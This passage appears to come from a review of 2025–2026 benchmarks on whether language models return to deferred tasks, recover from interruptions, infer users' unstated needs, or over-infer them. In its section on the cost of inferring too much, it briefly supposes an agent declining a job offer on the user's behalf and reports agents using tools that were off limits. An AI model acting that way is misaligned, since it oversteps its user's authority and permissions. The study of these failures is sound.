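| Single agent | 60.0 | 199 | 44.6 |
| To-do list | 62.8 | 134 | 37.5 |
| Optional nudges | 65.1 | 178 | 50.0 |
| Nudges every 60 minutes | 56.6 | 422 | 32.1 |
| Nudges every 30 minutes | 57.8 | 489 | 35.7 |
| Coordinator and helpers | 45.2 | 273 | 10.7 |
| Majority vote | 37.2 | 655 | 17.9 |
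| Unanimous vote | 35.3 | 279 | 16.1 |

The best average across all eight models was 65.1%, with optional nudges. The abstract wrongly attributes this score to a GPT-5.4 agent, which scored 79.1% in that configuration. GPT-5.3-Codex scored almost as high, 78.9%, without any aids. The average is lower because the other models include several small ones, such as three Qwen3 models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

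The ranking of the best configurations is fragile because every model went through the same week only once per configuration, and the lead of the optional nudges depends on one odd result. With the nudges, Qwen3-8B rose from 42.0% to 71.9%, while the larger Qwen3-32B scored 48.5%. Without Qwen3-8B, the to-do list would come first, at 65.0% compared with 64.1% for the nudges. The failure of the coordinator and its helpers is harder to attribute to chance, because seven of the eight models did worse with them than in any of the five single-agent configurations. The helpers looked up hidden information 1,661 times, about 16 times as often as the single agents without aids, but the coordinators often failed to act on it correctly.

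PM-Bench's menu lists every action, so the agent has to recognise when to act but doesn't have to recall what it promised to do. That part is harder in a chat, where nothing reminds the model of the second contract when the user asks for an acceptance email. But PM-Bench also requires agents to look up hidden information, which an ordinary chat model doesn't have to do, and this caused many of the failures. With optional nudges, agents completed 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock but only 10.0% of those that required checking another source. The total score therefore isn't a good estimate of how often a chat model would return to a postponed question. Bei and colleagues have since used PM-Bench to compare memory systems.

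### Returning to an interrupted report

A voice agent interrupted while reading out a list of results has an obvious unfinished task. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether five commercial agents would return to it. Each agent looked something up for a simulated user and began to report five items. The user then either asked it to pause and came back later, or asked a follow-up question. The agents had instructions to resume after either interruption.

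The table shows the percentage of cases in which each agent resumed its report and the percentage of items it never delivered.

| Agent | Resumed after pause | Resumed after question | Items omitted, pause | Items omitted, question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 100 | 90 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 80 | 30 | 8 | 61 |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 5 | 0 | 78 | 80 |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 95 | 55 | 6 | 40 |
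| Gemini 3.8 Live | 90 | 70 | 43 | 66 |

On average, the agents resumed in 74% of cases after a pause and 49% after a question. They answered the question every time, so they had evidently heard the user. He and colleagues suggest that a pause signals more clearly that the user wants to hear the rest, while a question gives the agent another goal. The user's return after a pause also prompts the agent to continue, whereas after a question the agent has to go back to the report unprompted.

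Each agent faced 20 cases per condition, so one case moves its score by five points, and a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points. GPT Live's drop from 100% to 90% is a difference of two cases. But all five agents resumed less often after a question, three of them by at least 20 points, so the general pattern is probably real. GPT Realtime 2 hardly ever resumed, which lowers both averages. Without it, they would be 91% and 61%.

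Gemini returned to its report in 90% of cases after a pause but still left out 43% of the items. A voice agent sends speech faster than the user hears it, so it may wrongly treat what it has sent as what the user has heard. Text chat doesn't have this problem because the earlier part of a reply stays on the screen. He and colleagues also count a complete restart as a failure to resume, although hearing the list again from the beginning only inconveniences the user.

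He and colleagues also tested what happens when users add a request while the agent is still working. When the user made five requests and added nothing, the agents reported all five results in 80% of cases on average. When the user added a sixth, every agent reported the new result at least 75% of the time, but the average share of complete reports fell to 59%. Some drop is expected because there are more results to omit. But if the agents were equally likely to omit each result, independently of the others, and the added request did not distract them, the share would fall only to about 77% (0.8 raised to the power 6/5). The added request therefore seems to have made the agents more likely to omit earlier results.

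Modi, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *EchoChain*, call this error objective displacement, in which the model answers the interruption and abandons the original task. They tested four voice models on 200 conversations in April 2026. Gemini Live 2.5 Flash made the error in 64 conversations, OpenAI's GPT-realtime in 35, and Amazon Nova Sonic 2 and Grok Voice Agent in 16 each. These counts overstate how often the error happens in everyday use, because a conversation entered the benchmark only after a model seemed to have failed in it. In 48 of the conversations, they also tested what happened when the user let the models finish speaking before adding the same information, and failures of all kinds fell from 92 to 55. The choice of conversations may explain part of that drop, but the interruptions probably caused some of the errors.

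### Recovery by type of interruption

What the user says when interrupting also matters. *IHBench* (Salimi, Ma and colleagues, June 2026) compared six types of interruption, using 45 invented calls in which an assistant follows a fixed procedure, such as scheduling an inspection. At each of the 428 interruptions in these calls, the model being tested receives the conversation so far as text or audio and gives the next reply. A language model then checks the reply against two to four requirements, and the reply passes only if it meets all of them.

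Salimi and colleagues tested 27 model configurations. The table shows pass rates for three of them, in percent.

| What the user does | What the model should do | GPT Realtime 1.5 | GPT Realtime 2 (medium) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a relevant detail or question | Address it and carry on | 82 | 76 | 75 |
| Switches topic | Address the new topic and steer back | 90 | 76 | 78 |
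| Objects | Calm the user and offer alternatives | 72 | 72 | 75 |
| Corrects an earlier statement | Use the correction and carry on | 68 | 73 | 63 |
| Is impatient | Skip the explanation and move ahead | 57 | 52 | 58 |
| Says "mm-hm" | Continue the sentence exactly | 13 | 19 | 68 |

The low scores for "mm-hm" have little to do with forgetting a task. Models typically failed by starting the sentence again, thanking the user for following along, or giving a new reply. An assistant that repeats half a sentence may annoy the user, but it can still complete the procedure. Most models handled topic switches well, and these are much closer to the job-offer case because the model has to deal with something new and then return to an unfinished task.

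That is surprising, because in Joi-Bench-Task, GPT Realtime 1.5 resumed its report after only 30% of questions and GPT Realtime 2 never did. The difference could arise because IHBench's instructions list the procedure's steps in order and its transcript stops exactly where the user interrupted. The agents in Joi-Bench-Task had to work out during a live conversation how much of the report the user had heard. IHBench also judges only the next reply, so a model can pass by returning to the procedure even if it would have left something out later. A text chat also gives the model an exact record of what it has said, so resuming may be easier there than the Joi-Bench-Task figures suggest.

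Individual verdicts in IHBench are uncertain. People who checked a sample agreed with the judge on 71% of decisions and with each other on 73%. Such errors matter less for the averages, and people ranked the five models they rated in the same order as the judge did.

### Losing the task, missing the moment or moving on

A model that never returns to a deferred task may no longer retain the details of the task. It may instead retain them but fail to act at the right time, or turn to another of the user's requests and stop there. These errors look the same to the user, but the tests partly distinguish them.

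The clearest evidence about losing track of a task comes from programming. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven coding agents on 200 software tasks in November 2026. The user gave the requirements for each task in stages. In one version, the agent worked on that task alone. In the other, the user switched it to four other unfinished tasks between stages and then explicitly told it to return, so it never had to notice that it should. Even so, the agents' average solve rate was 11.5 percentage points lower in the second version. Claude Opus 5 fell from 53.5% to 41.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol from 52.5% to 38.0%.

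The agents' earlier code stayed on disk, but they sometimes lost track of what they still had to do or confused one task with another. One agent carried out a later extension but left an earlier requirement unmet. Another was asked to submit a single task but planned to include changes from the other tasks. The sessions with switching were also much longer, so length may explain part of the drop. A user who talks about pensions and commuting before returning to the contracts also lengthens the conversation, although small talk probably interferes less than four similar programming tasks.

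Loss of this kind explains less in the other tests, because Mittal's study puts the whole instruction in the same message and the PM-Bench menu describes every action. PM-Bench mainly tests whether a model acts at the right moment, and a model can miss that moment simply by not checking. In one run, a task became due when a book that the user had reserved at the library changed status, but GPT-5.4 never checked the library's messages and did nothing. A model can also check and still miss a task. In another run, Qwen3-32B checked the time at 11:00 and selected a routine medicine, but left out a task that the user had rescheduled to the same hour.

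Joi-Bench-Task gives the best evidence that answering a question can displace a task, because the same agents had the same reports to finish after a pause and after a question. In TriggerBench, OpenAI's models likewise gave fewer reminders when the user's message also contained a question. IHBench suggests this is less of a problem when the instructions spell out the next step, but its models did not have to keep track of a live report.

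At one step in PM-Bench, GPT-5.4 had to carry out two actions, one that the current scene required and one that the user had announced earlier in the week. It did only the first. It is unclear from its choices whether it failed to notice that the older task was due, or noticed but settled for the more obvious one.

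## Needs that are implied but never stated

During its simulated week, an agent in PM-Bench is told what it has to do, but many users never state what they need. Someone who has compared two job offers and writes "That's settled, I'll hand in my notice on Monday" hasn't asked for anything. But if they mentioned earlier that their employer pays a bonus at the end of the month, they would probably want to know that resigning before then could cost them the bonus.

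### Reading what a message implies

A model has to work out what a user's words imply before it can meet an unstated need. Hota and Jokinen tested this step alone by asking 51 people and five models to classify 30 short messages as seeking information, seeking direction or expressing a feeling. GPT-4o matched the people's most common answer on 26 messages, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16, Llama 2 on 15, and GPT-3.5 on 10, which is no better than guessing.

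The participants often disagreed. On the median message, 72% chose the most common answer, and on the most ambiguous one only 43% did. GPT-4o's 87% is therefore at least as good as one would expect from a single participant. But Hota and Jokinen wrote the messages to fit the three types and asked the models to pick a type. A model that can label a message as a plea for guidance when asked may still answer it literally in a chat.

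### Adding something useful when the user is done

*ProactBench*, which Boson AI released in May 2026, tests whether models act on implied needs during a conversation. In one example, a user preparing an art installation that uses a projector writes that the paperwork is final, that they'll send it tonight, and that they'll load the car after work. Qwen3.5-397B praised the plan and wished the user luck. GPT-5.5 listed what to put in the car, including the projector's cable, an extension cord, tape and a backup copy on a USB stick. Another good reply would suggest loading last whatever the user will need first. The user asked for none of this, but it follows from what they said about the installation and the car.

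The benchmark covers three types of need:

| Type | When | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent | Turns 1–3 | Infer a need from one detail | A user outlining a design review mentions that the coordinator is away, and the model warns that the schedule may slip |
| Critical | Turns 4–7 | Combine several details | A user wants to save some ripe tomatoes but is about to leave for two nights, and the model points out that they won't keep |
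| Recovery | Turns 8–10 | Add something useful after the user signals that the task is done | The packing list |

Two other language models run the conversation with the tested model. The first, the Planner, receives the user's invented biography, the user's hidden goal and the conversation so far. It chooses what the user will reveal next, with at most one important detail per message, and whether the judge will score the reply. If the reply will be scored, the Planner writes the criteria for a pass, a partial pass and a fail before the tested model answers, and bases them only on details the user has already revealed. The second model, the User Agent, turns the Planner's instructions into a natural message in one of 24 communication styles, such as chatty and emotional. The tested model sees only the conversation, and nothing in it reveals that this is a test.

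The Planner isn't given the communication style, so it can't tailor the criteria to how a user talks. The judge, a separate model, compares the reply with the criteria without access to the biography or the style label. Because the criteria exist before the reply, the judge has less room to reward whatever sounds clever.

The researchers ran this procedure once, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the assistant, because running it separately for each model would have given every model a different conversation. This produced 198 conversations with 624 scored turns. Sixteen models then wrote new replies at those turns only, so they were continuing conversations that Gemini had begun. A more forthcoming assistant might have steered the user elsewhere. When the researchers remade 20 of the conversations with GPT-5.5 as the assistant, the models' ranking changed only moderately, with a rank correlation of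 0.80.

The table shows the percentage of turns that six of the models passed in April 2026.

| Model | Emergent | Critical | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.7 | 75.4 | 37.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.1 | 58.6 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 72.9 | 63.0 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.2 | 65.5 | 11.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 67.4 | 64.4 | 7.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.8 | 18.5 | 8.9 |

GPT-5.5 had the best recovery score, at 37.2%, and 14 of the 16 models passed fewer than 20% of the recovery turns. Of 1,079 failed recovery replies from eight models, 44% were pleasant sign-offs, 45% repeated the finished work, and only 4% offered a suggestion unconnected to the conversation. Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main problem, because 15 of the 16 models did no worse when the relevant detail came earlier in the conversation.

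Recovery scores are also hard to predict from other tests. Across the 16 models, six standard benchmarks of knowledge, science, coding, mathematics and instruction following correlate with each other at 0.83 on average. Emergent and critical scores correlate with these benchmarks about as strongly, at 0.80 and 0.86, but recovery scores correlate at only 0.51. For example, Kimi K2.6 beat GPT-5.5 on the programming test LiveCodeBench by 89.6 to 85.0, but passed only a fifth as many recovery turns. The researchers infer that the models differ in how they tend to behave as well as in what they can do. That is plausible, but 15 of the 16 models had recovery scores between 1% and 23%, and chance differences between models would weaken any correlation in such a narrow range.

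The scores are also less precise than 624 turns would suggest, because all the conversations come from 25 scenarios, each rewritten in up to ten styles, and many of the scored turns call for much the same suggestion. The choice of judge matters too, since GPT-5.4 both wrote the criteria and applied them. The researchers had other models judge the replies from 50 of the conversations, counting a partial pass as half. GPT-5.5 came first with each judge, but its lead on recovery turns varied widely, from 25.5 points with GPT-5.4 to 8.2 with Claude Opus 4.7 and 5.0 with Kimi K2.6.

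### Whether people want the extra help

The researchers also checked whether people like such additions. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite its recovery replies with the scoring criteria in its instructions, then showed people the old and new replies side by side without saying which was which. People preferred the new reply in 80% of the 144 comparisons that didn't end in a tie, and usually did so even when the old reply had already passed.

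This is good evidence that people would rather read a relevant suggestion than a friendly sign-off when there is something useful to suggest. It is weaker evidence about what users want from an assistant. The raters were reading someone else's conversation, so they didn't have to deal with an unrequested suggestion themselves, let alone one after every task. Gemini also had criteria specifying what to look for, whereas a model in ordinary use has to guess and will sometimes be wrong. The researchers built a need into every scored turn, so the comparison can't show how people react when the user only wants to say goodbye. The experiment therefore doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that users want this behaviour and don't see it as "nanny-style overreach".

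### Requirements that users leave to common sense

The needs in ProactBench follow from what the user has said. An agent with access to someone's phone may have to look for them. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested this in February with 205 requests to an agent that controls a simulated iPhone. The requests fall into four categories:

| Category | Requests | Example | What the user leaves unsaid |
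|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb during a medical appointment | Emergency contacts should still get through |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep current projects and files without a backup |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward an email thread to a new supplier | Remove internal comments about prices |
| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calls for a user with poor eyesight | Use larger text, high contrast and spoken guidance |

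Claude Opus 4.5 simulates the phone by following a written description of its apps and settings, including rules that the agent can't see. In one scenario, a user wants to share a colleague's AirPods, one earbud each, to listen to a podcast. Connecting the AirPods does what the user asked, but the phone is set to stereo with the balance shifted to the right, so the two listeners would not hear the same thing. The agent has to centre the balance, switch to mono and restart the podcast, which pauses when the phone switches to mono. The agent can discover all this by checking the settings. GPT-5.2 then compares the agent's actions and the final state of the phone with a list of three or more requirements, and the agent passes only if it meets them all.

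GPT-5.2-pro did best, passing 48.3% of the scenarios. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, Claude Opus 4.5 39.5% and Gemini 3 Pro 38.5%, while the best open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.1, passed 27.3%. GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the requirements in an average scenario, so it often did most of what the user would have wanted. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partly successful attempts and found that agents often acted without first checking things like the calendar or the current settings.

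These pass rates don't mean that agents mishandle half of all ordinary requests. A language model revised the draft scenarios until a strong model failed, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter discarded any that every strong model passed. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything, so they had to decide alone even when it would have been sensible to ask, such as whether to keep files that had no backup.

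### Answering the literal question

Sometimes a user asks one question because they want the answer to another. *AURA* (Li, Liu and colleagues, June 2026) gives the example of someone who asks "Where is Lin Wei?" to find out whether she is free to talk. The study takes place in a simulated town where anyone can see where the characters are and what they're doing, but an agent needs a tool to find out whether a character is busy, how they feel or what they secretly want. A judge scores each reply from 0 to 1 for how well it addresses the unstated need.

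Li and colleagues compared three agents on 100 such questions, all running on GPT-4o mini. One answered from what was publicly visible and scored 0.223. Another could use up to three tools while working out its answer and scored 0.733. The third, AURA, scored 0.804. It first had the model write down what the user might really want and estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1, the gap between that and the literal question.

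AURA may use a tool more times when the gap is larger: not at all below 0.2, once from 0.2 to 0.4, and up to three times from 0.6. For "Where is Lin Wei?", the model put the gap at 0.6. It stopped after two look-ups, having learned that she was busy.

The agent that scored 0.223 had no tools, so it couldn't have found out whether Lin Wei was busy even if it had inferred why the user was asking. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that literal answers miss most of what users want. Inferring the need accounts only for the much smaller gain from the ordinary tool-using agent's 0.733 to AURA's 0.804. The gain was largest, at 0.29, for questions about whether someone was available. For questions that hid a further goal, AURA did slightly worse than the ordinary tool-using agent.

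AURA also suggests which tools to use, but it scored higher, at 0.827, without those suggestions. Its benefit evidently came from deciding whether to look beyond the literal question.

### Unstated wishes in long projects

An assistant that works with someone for weeks can draw on more than a single question. *π-BENCH* (May 2026) simulates five users: a researcher, a marketer, a law trainee, a pharmacist and a financier. Each works with an agent over 20 sessions and starts every session with a short, incomplete request. Across the 100 sessions, the users have 524 "hidden intents", or wishes they don't mention at first, such as for the agent to keep using a file-naming rule from an earlier session.

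The agent can fulfil a hidden intent without prompting or ask a question that brings it out. If it does neither, the user eventually has to explain it. The benchmark calculates

proactivity = (fulfilled + asked about) / all hidden intents.

If a task has five hidden intents and the agent fulfils two, asks about one and leaves the user to explain the other two, its proactivity score is 3/5, or 60%. A separate completeness score measures how much of the required work the agent has done by the end, after it has had a chance to learn all the intents.

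GPT-5.4 had the highest average proactivity of nine models, at 67.0%, and a completeness of 65.6%. It also simulated the users and graded the open-ended work, which may have raised its scores. Kimi K2.5 was nearly as complete, at 61.6%, but its proactivity was only 43.1%, so its users had to spell out much more of what they wanted.

The gap between completeness and proactivity was widest in legal work that one person hands over to another, where they averaged 84.1% and 38.1%. Agents could usually draft the document but left the user to point out missing materials, obstacles and next steps. A model makes the same kind of mistake when it writes a polished acceptance email without mentioning the missing contract.

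Earlier sessions helped agents anticipate what users wanted. Removing the sessions that a later task depended on lowered the average proactivity of three models by 9.5 points, but lowered completeness by only 2.5. Without that history, the agents could still do the work once the user had explained it.

### Mistaking other speech for a request

A model that looks for unstated needs will sometimes find one where there is none. In September 2026, *Omni Demand Understanding* (Chen, Chu and colleagues) tested for this error with speech and video. Some of its 2,078 scenes contain a real request to an assistant, which may depend on a gesture, a sound or an earlier part of the conversation. Others contain only something that resembles a request, such as a question on television or a plea for help addressed to a friend. Actors recorded 277 of the scenes, and AI generated the rest. The models had to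 decide whether the user wanted anything from the assistant and, if so, what.

The table gives results for four of the models on scenes with sound only, in percent.

| Model | Details recovered from real requests | Scenes without a request in which it found one |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 Lite | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.1 | 31.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 66.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

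Seed 2.0 Lite was the best of 14 models at working out what users wanted, but it found a request in four out of five of the scenes that had none. Eleven of the 14 models made this mistake in more than half of those scenes. Questions, commands and complaints misled the models most, as did speech from recordings, background voices or people talking to someone else. Even for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most careful model, the error rate was 26 points above its average when the words came from the wrong source.

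Yet the models also did worse than their average on users' real but indirect requests, by about seven points with video and eight without. They seem to rely too much on whether the words sound like a request. Making such a model more likely to respond would probably help it catch indirect requests but also make it respond to speech from the television more often.

The error rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary living room, because Chen and colleagues rejected scripts in which the words alone made it obvious there was no request. Text chat is easier still, since nearly every message is meant for the model. But users also paste in letters and emails containing other people's requests. If the first company's offer letter ends with "Please confirm your acceptance by Friday", the model shouldn't conclude that the user wants it to write the acceptance.

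### The cost of inferring too much

Even a correct guess about what a user wants can make the answer worse. For example, when a user asks where Lin Wei is, the assistant may helpfully add that she is busy but then invent a reason. In a follow-up to the AURA study, eight people who could see the true state of the town compared AURA's answers with those of the ordinary tool-using agent. They rated AURA's answers as significantly less accurate and showed no clear preference on the other three measures. AURA's answers were also nearly twice as long, and Li and colleagues conclude that its tools support a smaller share of what it says.

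Inferring what a user wants can intrude on other people too. Lin Wei might not want an assistant to report her mood to everyone who asks where she is. Li and colleagues tested agents on 30 factual questions for which some tools were off limits. An agent that always used every tool used a forbidden one each time, and the ordinary tool-using agent did so in 25.6% of cases. AURA never did, because it classified the literal answer as enough and looked no further. A system that estimates what users want can therefore also detect when they want nothing more.

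An agent that can act has more ways to go wrong. If the user complains about Friday's deadline and the agent infers that they have lost interest in the second job, it could turn that company down before the user notices. Most of these tests would not catch an agent that went too far:

| Test | What inferring too much costs a model |
|---|---|
| *ProactBench* | A reply fails if its only suggestion is invented or unrelated, but needless extras beside a good suggestion would probably cost nothing |
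| Sirdeshmukh and Wetter | The agent fails if it breaks a listed requirement, such as not deleting a favourite file, but other unwanted changes cost nothing |
| Li and colleagues | Nothing in the main score, which measures only whether the reply addresses the unstated need |
| *π-BENCH* | Nothing in the proactivity score, however many needless questions the agent asks |
| Chen and colleagues | A lower score for detecting requests, which makes up 15% of the total |

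Fifteen percent is too little to deter a model from responding to everything. On the sound-only scenes, Seed 2.0 Lite has the highest total at 77.3, while Gemini 3.7 Flash has 72.9. Seed gains 7.1 points over Gemini by understanding real requests better and loses only 4.3 for much worse detection. A developer choosing a voice assistant for a room with a television might well still prefer Gemini.

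ProactBench acknowledges that models should learn when initiative is welcome instead of always taking it, and suggests adding data on what real users prefer. The benchmark could also include negative controls like those in TriggerBench. For example, the person with the installation might write that the car is packed, that they have checked everything against a list, and that they're going to bed. The best reply would be the short good-luck message that ProactBench now marks as a failure.

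## Why models answer the visible question instead

A model does exactly what the latest message asks when it writes only the acceptance email, wishes an artist luck instead of listing what to pack, or explains how long a rent payment takes while the user's screen is still visible to a client. Researchers have suggested that this narrow focus may come from how developers train models, how models find information in a long transcript, the chat format, or the influence of a model's own earlier replies. More than one of these explanations could be true, and few of the experiments behind them were designed to distinguish between them.

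### Training that rewards the next reply

In post-training, developers turn a model that continues text into an assistant. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, argue that this mostly rewards a reply for how good it looks on its own. A question looks less helpful than an answer, and its benefit comes a message or two later, after the scoring is done.

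Their alternative scores a reply by the conversation it leads to:

MR(m | h, g) = E[R*(h, m, f | g)],

where h is the conversation so far, m the reply, g the user's goal and f the turns that follow. The E stands for an average over possible futures, which the researchers produce by having another language model play the user. R* scores the whole conversation. It adds up how well the user's task turned out and how engaging a model judge found the exchange, then subtracts min(λ × tokens, 1), a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write.

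Suppose the user has sent one contract, promised the other, and asks "Which job should I take?" Reply A recommends the first job. Reply B sets out the first contract's good and bad points and says a recommendation must wait for the second. The following numbers are invented. Someone who judges only the reply gives A 0.8 and B 0.5. In ten simulated futures, four users who got reply A still send the second contract and end up with the better job, compared with nine who got reply B. The conversations average 1,000 tokens with A and 1,500 with B, λ is 0.0002, and both score 0.5 for engagement. Then

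MR(A) = 0.4 − 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7
MR(B) = 0.9 − 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.1

and the preference is reversed.

Wu and colleagues found the same reversal in a real case. A user asked for a function that splits a text file into words. The original model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote one immediately and wrongly assumed that the user wanted common words removed. The retrained model first asked about the user's preferences, then produced code that passed every test. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the original model's reply higher, but the multi-turn reward was much higher for the retrained model's question.

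Retraining also improved average results. In simulated conversations about hard maths problems, the best retrained version solved 16.5%, compared with 11.0% for the original model and 12.5% for the original when a prompt encouraged it to ask questions. The best evidence about the cause comes from a side experiment on document editing, where rewards that took the next one to three turns into account gave better results than rewards for the immediate reply alone, even when both had the same components.

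This explanation accounts well for premature answers and for questions that models fail to ask, but less well for the acceptance email. Mentioning the missing contract improves that reply itself, so even someone who scores one reply at a time should prefer it, provided they have read the conversation and notice the omission. They may not notice, since Fox and colleagues found that model judges usually miss what a clinical note leaves out. The remedy is also limited, because Wu and colleagues favour looking only two turns ahead to balance benefit against computation, and a contract that arrives after ten turns about pensions would fall outside that window. In their trial with 201 people, the retrained model cut the time spent on a document by 10.4%, but some participants complained that it asked for information they had already given.

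The habit of answering the visible question may begin before post-training. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that models tend to follow instructions even without being trained to, probably because their pretraining text contains so many instructions and answers.

Common tests have the same limitation as the rewards. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes static tests, which fix the conversation in advance and score the model's next reply, from interactive tests, in which the user's next message depends on what the model wrote. If the model asks a question, a static test can't give it credit for the information the user would have provided in response. MT-Bench, a widely used set of two-turn dialogues, is largely static.

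### Whether models anticipate the user's next message

If training gives a model little reason to look ahead, it may be bad at predicting what the user will do next. Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle tested this in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (April 2026). They let a model answer a question, added the marker that opens a user's turn, and had the model continue writing as the user. Another model, GPT-5.4-mini, judged whether the result was a genuine follow-up that reacted to something in the conversation.

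The table gives results on school maths problems for some of the 11 open-weight models. Temperature controls how random a model's wording is. At 0, the model always picks the most likely next token, and at 1, it sometimes picks less likely ones.

| Model | Problems solved (%) | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 0 (%) | Genuine follow-ups, temperature 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 41.6 | 1.0 | 13.7 |
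| Qwen3.5-27B | 95.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 96.8 | 0.8 | 18.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| GLM-4.7 | 95.3 | 1.2 | 15.2 |

Larger models solved far more problems but were no better at continuing as the user. Across all five question sets, the Qwen models usually repeated the original question, the gpt-oss models copied their own previous answer, and GLM-4.7 most often went on planning as if it were still the assistant. Some models could react when an answer was obviously incomplete. When the researchers cut off the end of the maths answer, GLM-4.7's success rate rose from about 1% to 55%, with messages such as "Complete your answer", while Qwen3.5-27B's stayed at zero.

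The near-zero rates probably make the models look worse than they are. Someone who has just received the right answer to a maths problem often has nothing to add. In conversations about health, where real users had written another message, even the small Qwen3.5-2B produced a genuine follow-up 36.7% of the time. A model may also anticipate a user's reaction while writing its own reply but be poor at writing the user's next message, a different task that assistants rarely need to do.

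Shekkizhar and colleagues retrained Qwen3.5-2B with the CollabLLM method, which scores only the assistant's replies. Reinforcement learning raised the model's follow-up rate on a set of instruction-following tasks from 1% to 10% and slightly improved its maths accuracy. Having the model imitate good conversations raised the rate to 48% but cut its maths accuracy from 62.9% to 40.3%. Rewarding a model for how conversations turn out therefore seems to teach it something about what users do next, at least in one small model.

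### Nothing to prompt the memory

The question "Have I sent you both contracts?" contains words that point back to the user's promise, but a request for an email accepting the first offer does not. Chat models relate each new token to earlier text through a mechanism called attention, which gives more weight to passages that match what the model is working on. On this account, the promise is still in the transcript, but nothing in the latest message points to it. That would explain why, in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o could still answer questions about a remark after 100,000 tokens but rarely acted on it unprompted.

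Repeating an instruction improves accuracy, as this account predicts. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025), Google's Gemini Flash was 18.0% accurate when the task appeared only at the top of a 16,000-token conversation on other subjects, and 44.3% accurate when the researchers repeated it. At 32,000 tokens, the figures were 16.2% and 44.3%. When the researchers replaced the conversation with the same amount of unrelated text, accuracy was 46.0%, so length alone can't explain the drop.

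A contract that never came is harder still to find, because the model has to notice missing text. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and asked which were missing. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, scored 71.2% on a measure that penalises both missed lines and wrongly named ones. When the researchers inserted foreign lines into poems instead, the three models they tested found nearly all of them. Marking each gap with a placeholder improved scores by 35.7% on average. Fu and colleagues suggest that models struggle because attention can't focus on text that isn't there. The job-offer case should be easier, because only one thing is missing and the user's promise marks its place, if the model looks back that far.

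If models miss pending requests for lack of a cue, a system could generate cues itself. *Memory That Looks Forward* (2026) describes a method by Chopra and colleagues that expands a user's goal into plausible next steps and searches the stored conversation for each one. If the goal is to write an acceptance email, one step might be checking the other offers. The method finds much more of the relevant material than a search for the goal alone, but it needs extra computation for every query.

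This account explains the effect of competing requests less well. In TriggerBench, adding a question didn't change the trigger's wording, so the cue was no weaker. The clearest case is unfinished tasks, which GPT-4.1 nearly always returned to when the user asked for nothing else, so it could evidently find them without verbal help. Something about having a question to answer then made it less likely to return to them, much as the model in Mittal's study followed a formatting rule less reliably when it also had a maths problem to solve.

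### A full reply to every message

If the training examples mostly follow each user message with a complete answer, a chat model will learn to give one whether or not it has enough information.

Nobody seems to have tested this in isolation, but Shaikh and colleagues measured how much chatbots include in their replies. They compared logs from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, where people used OpenAI's models, with MultiWOZ, where a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled what each turn did, and its labels agreed reasonably well with human labels on a sample. The chatbots gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for the people playing assistants.

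Chatbots also left most of the work of avoiding misunderstandings to the user. In conversations with chatbots, users asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the chatbot did. With human assistants, they asked only 1.7 times as many as the assistant. Users had to correct a misunderstanding in 18% of their turns with a chatbot and 3% with a person. Another correction was more likely after the first. In WildChat, 12% of opening turns signalled a problem of this kind, compared with 30% of turns immediately after one that did.

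The study's best-known figure, that language models clarify a third as often as humans, compares chatbots, which clarified in 2% of turns, with their own users, who clarified in 6%. The people playing assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of turns, so the figure doesn't show that chatbots clarify less than human assistants. The difference in follow-up questions is larger and remains when chatbots are compared with human assistants, although those assistants were mostly booking restaurants and trains, which requires asking for dates and numbers.

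The format can't fully explain premature answers, because some models answer early even when they have another option. In the medical test by Fang and colleagues, for example, Med42-70B could have waited but guessed at once. The format explains the silent acceptance email even less. A model that tends to say more than the user asked for has room for one sentence about the second contract, so it must be adding the wrong things.

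### Earlier answers that shape later ones

Once a model has recommended the first job, its recommendation becomes part of the text it works from. Laban and Hayashi suspected that this is why models recover so badly from early guesses. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by removing the guesses. They took 103 of the maths problems that Laban and Hayashi had cut into pieces and gave them to four models, from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. In one condition, the model saw the whole conversation. In the other, a short placeholder replaced each of its own replies.

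Accuracy partly recovered when the models' earlier replies were left out. On the problems that models now got right, they had often been misled before by a detail they had made up early on. In one conversation, faulty reasoning carried over from turn to turn until the model declared the problem impossible.

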